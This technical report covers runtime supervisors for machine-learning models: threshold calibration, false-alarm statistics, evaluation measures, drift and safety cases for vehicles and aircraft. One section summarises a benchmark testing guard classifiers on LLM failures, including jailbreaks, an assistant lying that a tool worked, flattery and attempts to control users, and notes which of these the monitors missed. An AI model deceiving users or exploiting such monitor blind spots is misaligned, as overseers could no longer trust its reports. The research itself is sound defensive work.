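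The probability is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, but they have only one. For 999 scores and a level of 1%, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution if the scores are continuous and the cases independent. The rate averages 1% but has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.6%. Designers who want to be 90% sure that their rate is at most 1% can set the threshold at the sixth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. Bates and colleagues also give a correction that holds for every level at once, so designers can change $\alpha$ later. It is stricter and would set the 1% threshold at the fourth-highest of 1,000 scores.

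The limit on false alarms does not guarantee any detection rate. A supervisor that assigned random anomaly scores would meet the same limit and detect almost nothing. Also, $p$ is not the probability that a case is normal.

Exchangeability is easy to violate. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold calibrated on the training images would be too low and cause extra false alarms. Calibration images from summer aren't exchangeable with images from winter. A run of 999 consecutive video frames is also a poor calibration set for other roads, because at ten frames a second it covers less than two minutes of one drive. Frames from many separate drives would be much better.

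### Whether collected failures help

Collected failures may still be useful if they resemble future ones. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* with 24 monitors built from three image datasets, two network designs and four scores. Two of the scores, energy and the highest softmax probability, need only the network's output, and the other two use hidden-layer values.

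The team tested each monitor on ordinary images mixed with one of nine threats. The threats were unknown classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. The team chose the threshold on four sets of separate labelled images: ordinary images alone, and ordinary images mixed with the tested threat, the eight other threats, or all nine. Even the set of ordinary images alone contained some failures, because the networks misclassified some of them.

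At first they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are justified. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold rejected every test image. This can happen because F1 gives no credit for accepting a correct answer. If 80% of the tuning images are errors, a supervisor that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, and 80% of its alarms are justified, for an F1 of 0.89. The team corrected this by repeating images of the rarer kind. They also tried a second measure, the g-mean:

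$$\sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Thresholds were best when the threat was known in advance. When it wasn't, tuning the threshold on ordinary images with the g-mean was better than tuning it on a mix of ordinary images and other threats. It gave better g-means on the test images and no significant difference in F1. Adding the actual threat to tuning images that already contained the eight others made no significant difference, probably because the others diluted it.

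In one example of the problem, the monitor measured how far hidden-layer values were from those in training, and it was tested on a standard adversarial attack on CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC stayed at 0.848 because only the threshold changed.

| Images used to choose the threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary and the attack in the test | 88% | 29% |
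| Ordinary and eight other threats | 61% | 16% |

The other threats included strange images that the network still classified correctly. The g-mean penalised rejecting them, which pushed the threshold too high for the attack. (Dang and colleagues picked this example because the results differed so much, so the typical gap is smaller.)

The result supports using ordinary data when the threat is unknown, but the g-mean thresholds would be unusable in many systems. Few drivers would accept a car whose supervisor rejected 32% of the network's correct answers. The g-mean also doesn't account for how rare failures are in service.

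### How many alarms are real

Suppose one case in 1,000 is a failure, and the supervisor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 failures, of which it catches 95. It also raises false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 acceptable cases, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. With the rates from the first row of the table above, only about one alarm in 350 would be real.

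Whether a precision of 9% is too low depends on the fallback. If an error does 50 times as much harm as a rejection, the 1,094 alarms do 1,094 units of harm and prevent 4,750, so the supervisor is worth using. That ratio is plausible if the fallback is a larger model that takes another second. If the fallback is a human driver, the driver will soon learn that ten of every eleven alarms are false and may start to ignore them, in which case the detection rate doesn't help much.

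When cases can wait to be judged in a batch, designers can directly limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ cases. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases is then at most $\alpha$, on average over calibration sets. Rare failures require many calibration scores. For example, with $\alpha$ at 10%, flagging a single fraud among 1,000 payments requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 calibration scores.

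A car's supervisor has to decide on every frame whether to raise an alarm. At ten frames a second, there are 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 produces 3.6 false alarms an hour if the frames are independent.

But neighbouring frames are usually very similar, so rejected frames tend to come in runs. The average is still 3.6 an hour. If low sun typically causes a run of 18, the driver experiences one false alarm about every five hours, lasting nearly two seconds.

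Dependence between frames also weakens the benefit of averaging scores over several frames. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold stays at the level that one frame in 10,000 exceeds. If three frames are independent, their average has a much smaller spread and practically never crosses the threshold. With a correlation of 0.9 between frames, the spread shrinks by only 3%, and about 2.1 averages an hour cross it. Designers can find the rate most reliably by running the whole alarm logic, including the averaging, on recordings of normal driving and counting the separate alarms. If there are none in 30 hours, and alarms occur independently, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten hours.

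### Recalibration after drift

A threshold can become wrong without being changed, because cameras age, seasons change, and suppliers update their models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* lists such drift among the causes of novel inputs. If scores follow a bell curve and all rise by one standard deviation, a false alarm rate of 1% becomes 9%. If scores fall, the supervisor raises fewer alarms but may miss more failures, which is harder to notice than extra false alarms.

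Pooling p-values can reveal a drift that is too small to show in single cases. Fisher's method adds up $-2\ln p$ over many recent cases and raises an alarm if the total is higher than chance would explain. Its usual threshold assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples and three times as many new cases as calibration scores, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. They provide a corrected threshold.

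Once the designers have confirmed a drift, they can collect new calibration data and reset the threshold. They need labels for this, because recent data may contain failures. If they calibrate on unchecked images from a foggy month, the supervisor will accept fog whether or not the network can handle it. Frequent automatic recalibration can similarly miss slow damage, because a lens that gets slightly dirtier each week never looks unusual compared with the week before. Comparing new data with the original calibration set would expose the change.

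Recalibration restores the false alarm rate, but it may do so by letting errors through. If we treat the corruption in Weiss and Tonella's digit images as drift, their results show how large this effect can be. At the 10% setting, the false alarm rate had risen to 38%. The looser threshold from the 1% setting brings it down to about 7%, but accepted errors rise from 2 to 13 per 100 images. In a case like this, designers need to retrain or replace the network before they loosen the threshold.

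## How do we know whether a supervisor works?

A supervisor with a sensible anomaly score and a carefully chosen threshold may still do no better than rejecting results at random. Researchers test it by running it on inputs for which they know the right decision. Their conclusion depends on which inputs they choose and what they count.

The framework that Henriksson and colleagues proposed in 2019 fixes both, so that different supervisors face the same test. It arranges four datasets into six cases, each of which pairs ordinary inputs with outliers that the supervisor should reject:

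- handwritten digits, with characters from other alphabets as outliers
- CIFAR-10 photographs, with Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers
- a simulated motorway in sunshine, with the same motorway in fog as outliers
- the same sunny motorway, with city streets as outliers
- real daytime drives in dry weather, with night drives as outliers
- the same daytime drives, with drives in rain as outliers

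The paper reports results for three of these cases. The supervisor in the CIFAR-10 case used the highest softmax probability, and the supervisor in the two motorway cases was a variational autoencoder.

### Seven measures and a curve

The framework has seven measures because each one can hide something that another reveals.

| Measure | Softmax, CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder, fog | Autoencoder, city |
|---|---|---|---|
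| AUROC | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (precision is the share of alarms that are justified) | 0.836 | 1 | 1 |
| Detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5% | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision when the supervisor catches 95% of outliers | 62.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of outliers accepted when the supervisor rejects 95% of ordinary inputs | 0.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage at which accuracy returns to its original level | 22.6% | – | – |
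| Largest coverage with no outliers accepted | 0% | 50% | 62% |

The softmax supervisor's other figures are much worse than its respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.857. It would have to reject about 5,750 of the 10,000 ordinary photographs to catch 95% of the outliers. A threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the ordinary photographs would still let through 22 outliers, and no threshold excludes every outlier.

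The coverage figures come from the risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among accepted results (the risk) changes as the supervisor accepts fewer results. For the ten results from the start of this report, coverage is 100% and the risk is 50% with no supervisor. Thresholds of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10 reduce coverage to 80%, 60% and 40%, and the risk to 38%, 33% and 25%.

In the CIFAR-10 case, the network classified 91.9% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Henriksson and colleagues counted every answer on an outlier as wrong, so accuracy on the mixed set of 20,000 images was only about 46%. To restore 91.9% accuracy, the supervisor could accept only 22.6% of the images, or about 4,500, which meant rejecting more than half of the network's correct answers. A supervisor that rejected exactly the outliers would have restored it at a coverage of 50%. The curve also showed errors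 among the last images to be rejected, where the network was most confident.

The autoencoder has the opposite problem, since its perfect scores leave nothing to compare. Henriksson and colleagues learned more from the plotted anomaly scores. The scores for city streets were closer than those for fog to the scores for the sunny motorway, so city streets were the harder case. The two values in the last row of the table reflect only the number of outliers, so they don't show that fog was harder. The city test had 788 ordinary images and 488 outliers, so a perfect supervisor accepts 62%. The fog test had almost equal numbers of each, which gives 50%.

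AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the scores of ordinary inputs and outliers are, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two supervisors both give ordinary inputs scores of 0.10 and 0.11. One gives outliers 0.12 and 0.13, and the other gives them 0.80 and 0.90. Both have an AUROC of 1, but if a dirty lens raises every score by 0.02, the first will start to reject ordinary inputs. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) proposes a measure, AUTC, that rewards a wide gap between the two groups. But a designer can widen the gap by rescaling the scores without changing any decisions, so the gap should be compared with how much the scores drift in service.

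AUROC also depends on what counts as unwanted. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) points out that tests for outliers and tests for errors use the same formula with different labels. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 810 ordinary photographs. Rejecting one of them lowers a supervisor's AUROC for outliers, because the photograph is not an outlier, but improves its risk-coverage curve, because the network's answer was wrong.

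### Errors stopped, errors let through, good results lost

To decide whether to install a supervisor, engineers need to know what it would change. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) define three measures for this in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain is the hazard that the supervisor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work that the system loses when the supervisor intervenes.

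In their general form, these measures need a score for everything that happens after each output, such as a collision or progress along the route. Dario and colleagues use a simpler form that treats each image separately and gives every error the same weight. For $n$ test images,

$$SG = \frac{\text{errors rejected}}{n} \qquad RH = \frac{\text{errors accepted}}{n} \qquad AC = \frac{\text{correct results rejected}}{n}$$

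Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. The supervisor rejects a share $SG + AC$ of all images, so the error rate among the accepted ones is

$$\frac{RH}{1 - SG - AC}$$

A supervisor that rejected the same share of images at random would, on average, have a safety gain of

$$(SG + AC)(SG + RH)$$

This last figure is easy to work out, and it can change the verdict on a supervisor. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using test images with altered brightness. One used features from a separate autoencoder and had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. It rejected 48.8% of the images, and random rejection of that many would have a gain of 0.158, so the monitor did slightly better than chance. The other used features from the classifier's own hidden layers. Its gain was 0.074, its hazard 0.251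 and its cost 0.154. Random rejection would also have a gain of 0.074. (The paper doesn't make this comparison. It presents the monitors as illustrations of the measures, and made no attempt to find the best ones.)

### Three supervisors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to their runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. Each image contained one runway. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images, by missing the runway or by drawing a box that didn't overlap it closely enough.

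Three checks were tested, alone and together. The position check rejects an image if the aircraft is outside the approach cone. The image check compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. The last-layer check records the range of raw values in the detector's last layer when the detector finds a runway correctly, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside that range. This last check is a supervisor in the strict sense only if the supplier makes those values available.

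The first three columns of figures below give the published results per 1,000 images. The last three are calculated from them and do not appear in the paper.

| Checks used | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Images rejected | Errors stopped by random rejection | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 46 | 156 | 159 | 205 | 41 | 19.6% |
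| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 191 | 39 | 19.9% |
| Last layer | 40 | 162 | 66 | 106 | 21 | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 74 | 127 | 275 | 349 | 70 | 19.5% |
| Position and last layer | 74 | 127 | 203 | 277 | 56 | 17.6% |
| Image and last layer | 71 | 131 | 202 | 273 | 55 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 408 | 82 | 17.7% |

Together, the three checks have a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311. They correctly reject about half of the sources of error, as Dario and colleagues report, but they reject 41% of all images to do so, and rejecting 41% at random would stop 41% of the errors. Among the images that get through, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. If every image counted as an approach, a pilot would lose the system on two approaches in five and could trust the remaining results hardly more than before.

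Most of the benefit comes from the last-layer check. About 38% of its alarms are for real errors, nearly twice the share expected from random alarms. The position and image checks are barely distinguishable from random rejection. In the full test set, the position check stopped about 102 errors, while random rejection stopped 92 on average. A gap of ten could easily arise by chance. When the position and last-layer checks are already in place, adding the image check rejects another 131 images per 1,000 and stops about 23 more errors. The error rate among these extra rejected images is roughly the same as among the images accepted before the image check was added.

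Dario and colleagues also note that combining the checks gains nearly as much as the sum of their separate gains, which they take as evidence that the checks complement each other. Independent random rejection would produce the same pattern. Three random supervisors with the same rejection rates would stop 41, 39 and 21 errors when used separately, a sum of 101, and 86 when combined.

These figures show that the detector was about as reliable outside the cone as inside it, at least on these images. The position check may still be worth having, since it is meant to enforce the operating conditions rather than to find errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the supervised system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

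### The same supervisors on damaged images

The second experiment repeated the test on five kinds of damaged image: too bright, out of focus, foggy, noisy, and blurred as if by frosted glass. Each kind had three levels of severity, which made 15 versions of the 2,212 images. The experiment left out the position check because the damage did not change the aircraft's recorded position.

The image check stopped every error in six of the 15 conditions, but in each of those six it rejected at least 998 of every 1,000 images, so it could hardly have missed any. The table gives figures per 1,000 images for five conditions. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

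| Damage | Errors without a supervisor | Images rejected | Errors stopped | Errors stopped by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strong | 605 | 1,000 | 605 | 605 |
| Out of focus, medium | 421 | 1,000 | 421 | 421 |
| Fog, strong | 293 | 947 | 281 | 277 |
| Fog, mild | 242 | 400 | 89 | 97 |
| Frosted glass, medium | 386 | 194 | 60 | 75 |

In mild fog, the image check stopped fewer errors than randomly rejecting the same number of images would have. It correctly flagged many of the images as unusual, but whether it flagged a foggy image was unrelated to whether the detector got that image wrong.

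This comparison understates the value of a check whose main use is to tell one set of conditions from another. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 images are ordinary and 100 have strong noise, which causes errors on 82% of them. The image check would reject all 100 noisy images and 172 of the ordinary ones, stopping 119 of the 263 total errors. Rejecting 272 images at random would stop about 72. The check's value depends on how often bad conditions occur and how badly the detector handles them, so testing one condition at a time can't measure it.

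The last-layer check was the best of the three on ordinary images but failed on noisy ones. With strong noise, it rejected 132 images per 1,000 and stopped 47 errors, while rejecting the same number at random would stop 108. This is possibly because it examines the values behind each box the detector draws. If noise makes the detector miss the runway, the check has no box to examine and raises no alarm. Dario and colleagues recommend removing clearly unusual images first and using the last-layer check on the rest.

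### Keeping the test failures out of the design

A supervisor will look better than it is if its designers built it using the failures it is tested on. Henriksson and colleagues therefore allow designers to use the training data and the network's parameters, but not the outliers in the test. This rule is hard to apply to language models, because a guard classifier from a large supplier may have learned from almost every known kind of misuse.

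Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, train their own guard classifiers on data that deliberately leaves out seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, uses these failures only for testing. The seven include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), extreme flattery, insecure code and false claims that a software tool worked. Another language model checked samples of the training data for these failures.

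With its threshold set to reject 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a guard classifier based on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of harmful conversations of the kinds it was trained on, but an average of 39% across the seven new kinds. Among the new kinds, it caught 83% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, 0.6% of those in which the assistant lied about a missing or failed tool, and none of those with insecure code. On the last two, it did worse than flagging 1% of conversations at random would have.

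Adding a check for unfamiliar conversations raised the average from 39% to 45%. The check measured how far the guard classifier's internal values were from those for safe training conversations. The benchmark also includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili, a language absent from the guard's training data. The combined supervisor rejected 98% of these, although its false alarm rate on familiar text was 1%.

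After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the check, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed the same. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they confirm that the inputs are harmless. The result is encouraging, but the fix worked because they knew which language to add. Another unfamiliar but harmless kind of input might well cause just as many false alarms until somebody notices.

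### Keeping the supervised model the same

Supervisors that use a model's output can only be compared fairly on the same model. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and used images of pure noise as one set of outliers. When the supervisor used the highest softmax probability as its signal, its AUROC for the noise images was 0.99 on DenseNet-121, 0.98 and 0.84 on two versions of another design, and 0.33 on VGG16. A value below 0.5 means that VGG16 was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs.

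Comparing supervisors across different networks can even reverse their ranking. The team also tested ODIN, a detector that uses the network's gradients to alter the image slightly before checking the softmax probability. With house numbers as outliers, the plain softmax score had an AUROC of 0.888 on one network, and ODIN had 0.835 on the same network. ODIN had 0.972 on DenseNet-121, so comparing that figure with the softmax score's 0.888 would make ODIN look much better. The team also found that detection improved with the quality of the network, so a supervisor may appear better only because its network was easier to supervise.

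Guerin and colleagues stress that their results hold only for a particular model in a particular setting, and that the same method is not guaranteed to work as well elsewhere. A team that replaces VGG16 with DenseNet-121, or whose supplier updates its model, would have to repeat its tests even if the supervisor's code stayed the same.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A test that scores each image separately counts an alarm as correct even if it comes after the crash, when it is useless. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore also measure when the alarm comes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that have learned to act by trial and error. It sets each detector's threshold on normal runs, disturbs the system at a known moment, and counts the steps until the first alarm after that. If the detector raises no alarm, the benchmark records the last step of the run.

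Suppose the disturbance comes at step 200 of 1,000. A detector that first raises an alarm at step 260 has a delay of 60 steps, and one that never raises an alarm has a delay of about 800. A detector that raises an alarm at every step has almost no delay, so the delay is meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* also includes null baselines to help avoid mistaking a detector like this for a skilled one.

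Two other papers test supervisors for robots whose models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses 600 recorded runs and measures how much of a failed run has passed when the supervisor first detects the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses an accuracy measure that gives less credit for later detections. Both also report results on tasks that were not in the supervisor's training, because a supervisor may learn only what failure looks like in a few particular tasks.

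### What happens to the whole system

Timing is one reason good results on single images may not carry over to a whole vehicle. Another is that the fallback has its own consequences, as Guerin and colleagues demonstrated with a simulated car that brakes when its network detects a pedestrian ahead. The supervisor rejected images with too little contrast and detection boxes that appeared too suddenly to be plausible. Any alarm stopped the car. The team ran the same scene 53 times with different disturbances, such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

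| What the test counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The supervisor stopped three quarters of the errors on individual images and rejected few good results. But accidents occurred in about 15% of the runs without it, and it prevented only half of them. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80%. A full run lasted 220 images, but a single false alarm could end it. If 6.5% of images caused false alarms independently, the first would come after about 15 images on average.

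The simulation overstates the disruption from false alarms, because a real car could drive on afterwards. It also overstates the supervisor's effectiveness, because the simulated car stopped instantly. A test with realistic braking and a way to resume driving could change both figures considerably.

False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another experiment, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing place from a camera image, and a supervisor checked the candidates for roads and buildings. If it rejected them all, the drone opened a parachute where it was. When each candidate was scored separately, the supervisor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When the score was based on where the drone came down, the gain was 0.108 and the hazard 0.212, so the supervisor removed only about a third of the danger. Rejecting a good landing place could force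 the drone to take a worse one, and on some images the outcome was more dangerous with the supervisor than without it.

Other work has since used the same measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, for example, compares supervisors for a car's perception system with them. But researchers still choose their own datasets and scenarios, and Ferreira and colleagues call for a shared benchmark that covers several kinds of vehicle. They also want tests to measure the supervisor's computing time and memory, since an accurate supervisor is of little use if the on-board computer can't run it fast enough.

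A simulator can replay a scene exactly, with and without the supervisor, which no road test can do. Ferreira and colleagues describe one such test by Cofer and colleagues, in which the supervisors prevented every case where a network would have steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway. But real roads and runways present situations that nobody programmed into the simulator. Recordings from real journeys contain some of those situations, but they can't show what would have happened after an alarm, and someone has to label them before anyone can count the errors. Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating such evaluations periodically because operating conditions change.

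## How is a supervisor designed around a given model?

The tests described so far judge a finished supervisor. Before there is anything to test, engineers have to decide what the supervisor is for and what it can use, roughly in this order:

1. List the hazards.
2. State what the supervisor must catch, and how fast.
3. Establish which signals the model exposes.
4. Choose an anomaly score that suits the hazard.
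5. Collect data, including the model's own errors.
6. Set the threshold.
7. Combine evidence over time.
8. Choose the fallback.
9. Test the whole system.
10. Watch for drift, and repeat the work when the model changes.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents most of these decisions for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its operating conditions are very easy: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team published the code, the data and the safety case, which needed 34 items of evidence and documentation even for these conditions.

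### Hazards and the time available

SMIRK can miss a pedestrian or brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but a driver watching the road can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

The supervisor's task is to prevent ghost braking. It fits into the system as follows:

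1. The radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds.
2. A neural network, the supervised model, checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the detection is plausible (pedestrians do not fly, for example).
5. If every check passes, the car brakes at full force.

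When the network finds no pedestrian, the sequence ends at step 2 and the supervisor never runs, so it can't catch a missed pedestrian. It can only cause more misses, because a false alarm from the supervisor cancels the braking for a real person.

The 4 seconds also set the deadline. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in that time. If it brakes at 8 m/s², a plausible value for dry asphalt, it needs 24 metres to stop, which leaves 54 metres, or 2.8 seconds, before it must start braking. The recognition component took at most 52 milliseconds per image in the tests, so it has plenty of time unless the pedestrian appears close to the car.

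Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that a supervisor can't pause the physical world while it computes. So it has to recognise unsafe behaviour early enough to prevent it, and engineers may not know in advance how early that is.

### Signals and score

SMIRK's network is a version of YOLOv5, an open-source object detector, so the team could have read its hidden layers. But the supervisor uses only the camera image, the box that the network draws and the radar data, so it would also work with a detector whose hidden layers were inaccessible, as long as it returned its boxes.

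To prevent ghost braking, the supervisor has to detect when the object in the box doesn't look like a person. The team used an autoencoder's reconstruction error for this, and at first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a traffic cone changed the error too little to stand out from the background. The team then tried three ways of cropping the image to the area around the box, and stretching the box's contents to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

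An autoencoder that receives only the contents of a box no longer directly checks the weather or the light. A real car would need a separate check for those, such as one based on the image properties that Torens and colleagues used on their drone.

### Data and threshold

The team generated its images from 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with outliers. The scenes used eight pedestrians, including a child and a road worker. The outliers were five plain shapes (a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder) that represented anything on the road that is not a person.

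No pedestrian or shape appeared in more than one of the three datasets. Developers trained and adjusted the system on three adults and the cylinder, and tested it internally on two other adults, the sphere and the cone. Engineers from a different company, who had not helped develop the network, then ran the final verification on a businesswoman, the child, the road worker, the cube and the pyramid. Without this separation, a network could have passed by memorising the eight pedestrians.

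The model's errors also influenced the data. The team found that the network could not tell pedestrians from shapes unless its training images included some cylinders. Even after that training, it drew 444 false boxes within 80 metres in the internal test, which was more than the requirements allowed. Cones accounted for more of these boxes than spheres did.

The team set the threshold for the reconstruction error at 0.004 so that the supervisor would reject roughly as many validation images as there were outliers among them. If a validation set contained 300 outliers, the threshold would lie just below the 300th-highest error. For every outlier it accepts, the supervisor therefore rejects one pedestrian image. This method also ties the threshold to the share of outliers in the validation set, which is a poor guide to how often a car meets them.

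The plotted errors also showed that the autoencoder couldn't reliably separate cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The table gives the results within 80 metres. A false detection is a box on a shape or a box that overlaps a real pedestrian too little (IoU below 0.5).

| | Internal test, network alone | Internal test, with supervisor | Verification, network alone | Verification, with supervisor |
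|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 101,320 | 101,300 | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |

In the internal test, the supervisor removed 431 false detections and lost only 20 correct ones. In the verification, it removed 307 false detections, including all those on shapes, but it lost 2,762 correct ones, or nine for every false detection removed.

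In the published results, 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections were of the road worker, 203 were of the child and 13 were of the businesswoman. All of them were within 50 metres. The autoencoder probably treated a person in work clothes as an anomaly because it had been trained on three adults in casual or business clothes. The paper's discussion concentrates instead on the network's trouble with children who are far away.

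Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but one is in doubt. It limits the share of five-image sequences in which the system misses a pedestrian at least twice. The limit is 1% in the written requirement but 3% in the results table. The network alone had a rate of 0.13%. Adding the supervisor raised it to 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the written one.

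### Evidence over time

A camera that delivers ten images a second lets the supervisor judge the same object several times. SMIRK applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so once the supervisor rejects an object, SMIRK never brakes for it. SMIRK can use this rule because only one object can appear at a time.

To illustrate the rule's benefits and drawbacks, suppose the network reports a pedestrian in every image. The supervisor rejects that report in 90% of images of a cone and wrongly rejects it in 4% of images of a person, and errors in successive images are independent.

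| Rule | Car brakes for the cone | Car doesn't brake for the person | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first rejection is final | 10% | 4% | None |
| Brake if any of three images passes | 27% | Under 0.01% | Up to 0.2 s |
| Brake if two of three images pass | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.1 to 0.2 s |

If the first rejection is final, the cone can't be accepted on a later image, but a person who is wrongly rejected stays rejected. Taking a majority of three images does better on both counts and adds a delay of at most 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 70 km/h. As with averaged scores, the real gain would be smaller because neighbouring images are so similar.

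He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, use rules with explicit time limits. Their system, developed with NASA and tested in a flight simulator, uses a network to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the centre line as it rolls down the runway. Many of the rules have the form

$$\neg\,\Box_J\,\neg p$$

where $\Box_J$ means "throughout the time interval $J$". The rule says that condition $p$ must not be false for the whole interval. For example, an aircraft that is already near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing further right for 10 seconds. The supervisor tolerates short lapses because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms.

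A supervisor's time limit for raising an alarm has to suit how quickly the danger develops. An aircraft moving at 3 m/s, at an angle of 5° to the runway, drifts 2.6 metres sideways in 10 seconds. At 10 m/s it drifts 8.7 metres, which could take it off the runway before the alarm.

### A simple controller as fallback

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, the best-known arrangement for a fallback. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly stands by. A switch keeps the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still recover from whatever happens next. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example, since its backup flight controller uses the older and simpler control laws of the 747.

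For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might just brake. If the car travels at speed $v$, brakes at $a$ and checks its position every $\Delta t$ seconds, the complex controller may stay in charge as long as the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d - v\,\Delta t \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 70 km/h, with checks every 0.1 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the right-hand side is 23.6 metres. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the complex controller can run for three more cycles, which brings the distance down to 24.2 metres. Another cycle would reduce it to 22.2 metres, so the switch applies the brakes, and the car stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

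This works however badly the complex controller behaves, even if nobody knows why it failed. However, the switch needs a distance measurement from a source other than the network. SMIRK's radar provides one, but a simple controller that braked for every radar echo would cause the ghost braking the supervisor is meant to prevent.

A supervisor can also correct single actions instead of taking over. Könighofer and colleagues describe "shields" that either remove unsafe actions before a controller chooses or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Engineers compute a shield from a formal safety rule and a model of the surroundings. Checking every situation in advance can require huge tables. Checking during operation avoids them, but one such method has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer.

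He and Schumann follow ASTM F3269, an aviation standard with a plan much like Simplex. Engineers treat the network's output as untrusted and certify the supervisor, the switch and the fallback as conventional software. He and Schumann add a second network as an intermediate step. The first network steers better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens. When that happens, the supervisor switches to the second network, which steers worse on a clean lens but is less sensitive to dirt. The supervisor uses the conventional fallback only if neither network meets the requirements.

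Switching is itself risky, because two controllers may output quite different steering angles. The design can phase one controller out gradually, and another rule limits how often the system may switch back and forth. The paper explains these rules but doesn't report how often the supervisor switched correctly.

### A person or a safe stop

Handing over to a person takes time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 70 km/h the car covers 194 metres in 10 seconds.

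SMIRK avoids this delay because the driver never stops driving. When the supervisor raises an alarm, SMIRK doesn't brake, and the driver remains responsible, as in a car without the system. A self-driving car with the same detector and supervisor would lack this fallback. If the supervisor rejected the detection of a real pedestrian, nobody would be responsible for avoiding that pedestrian, so engineers couldn't reuse the design without a new analysis of its hazards.

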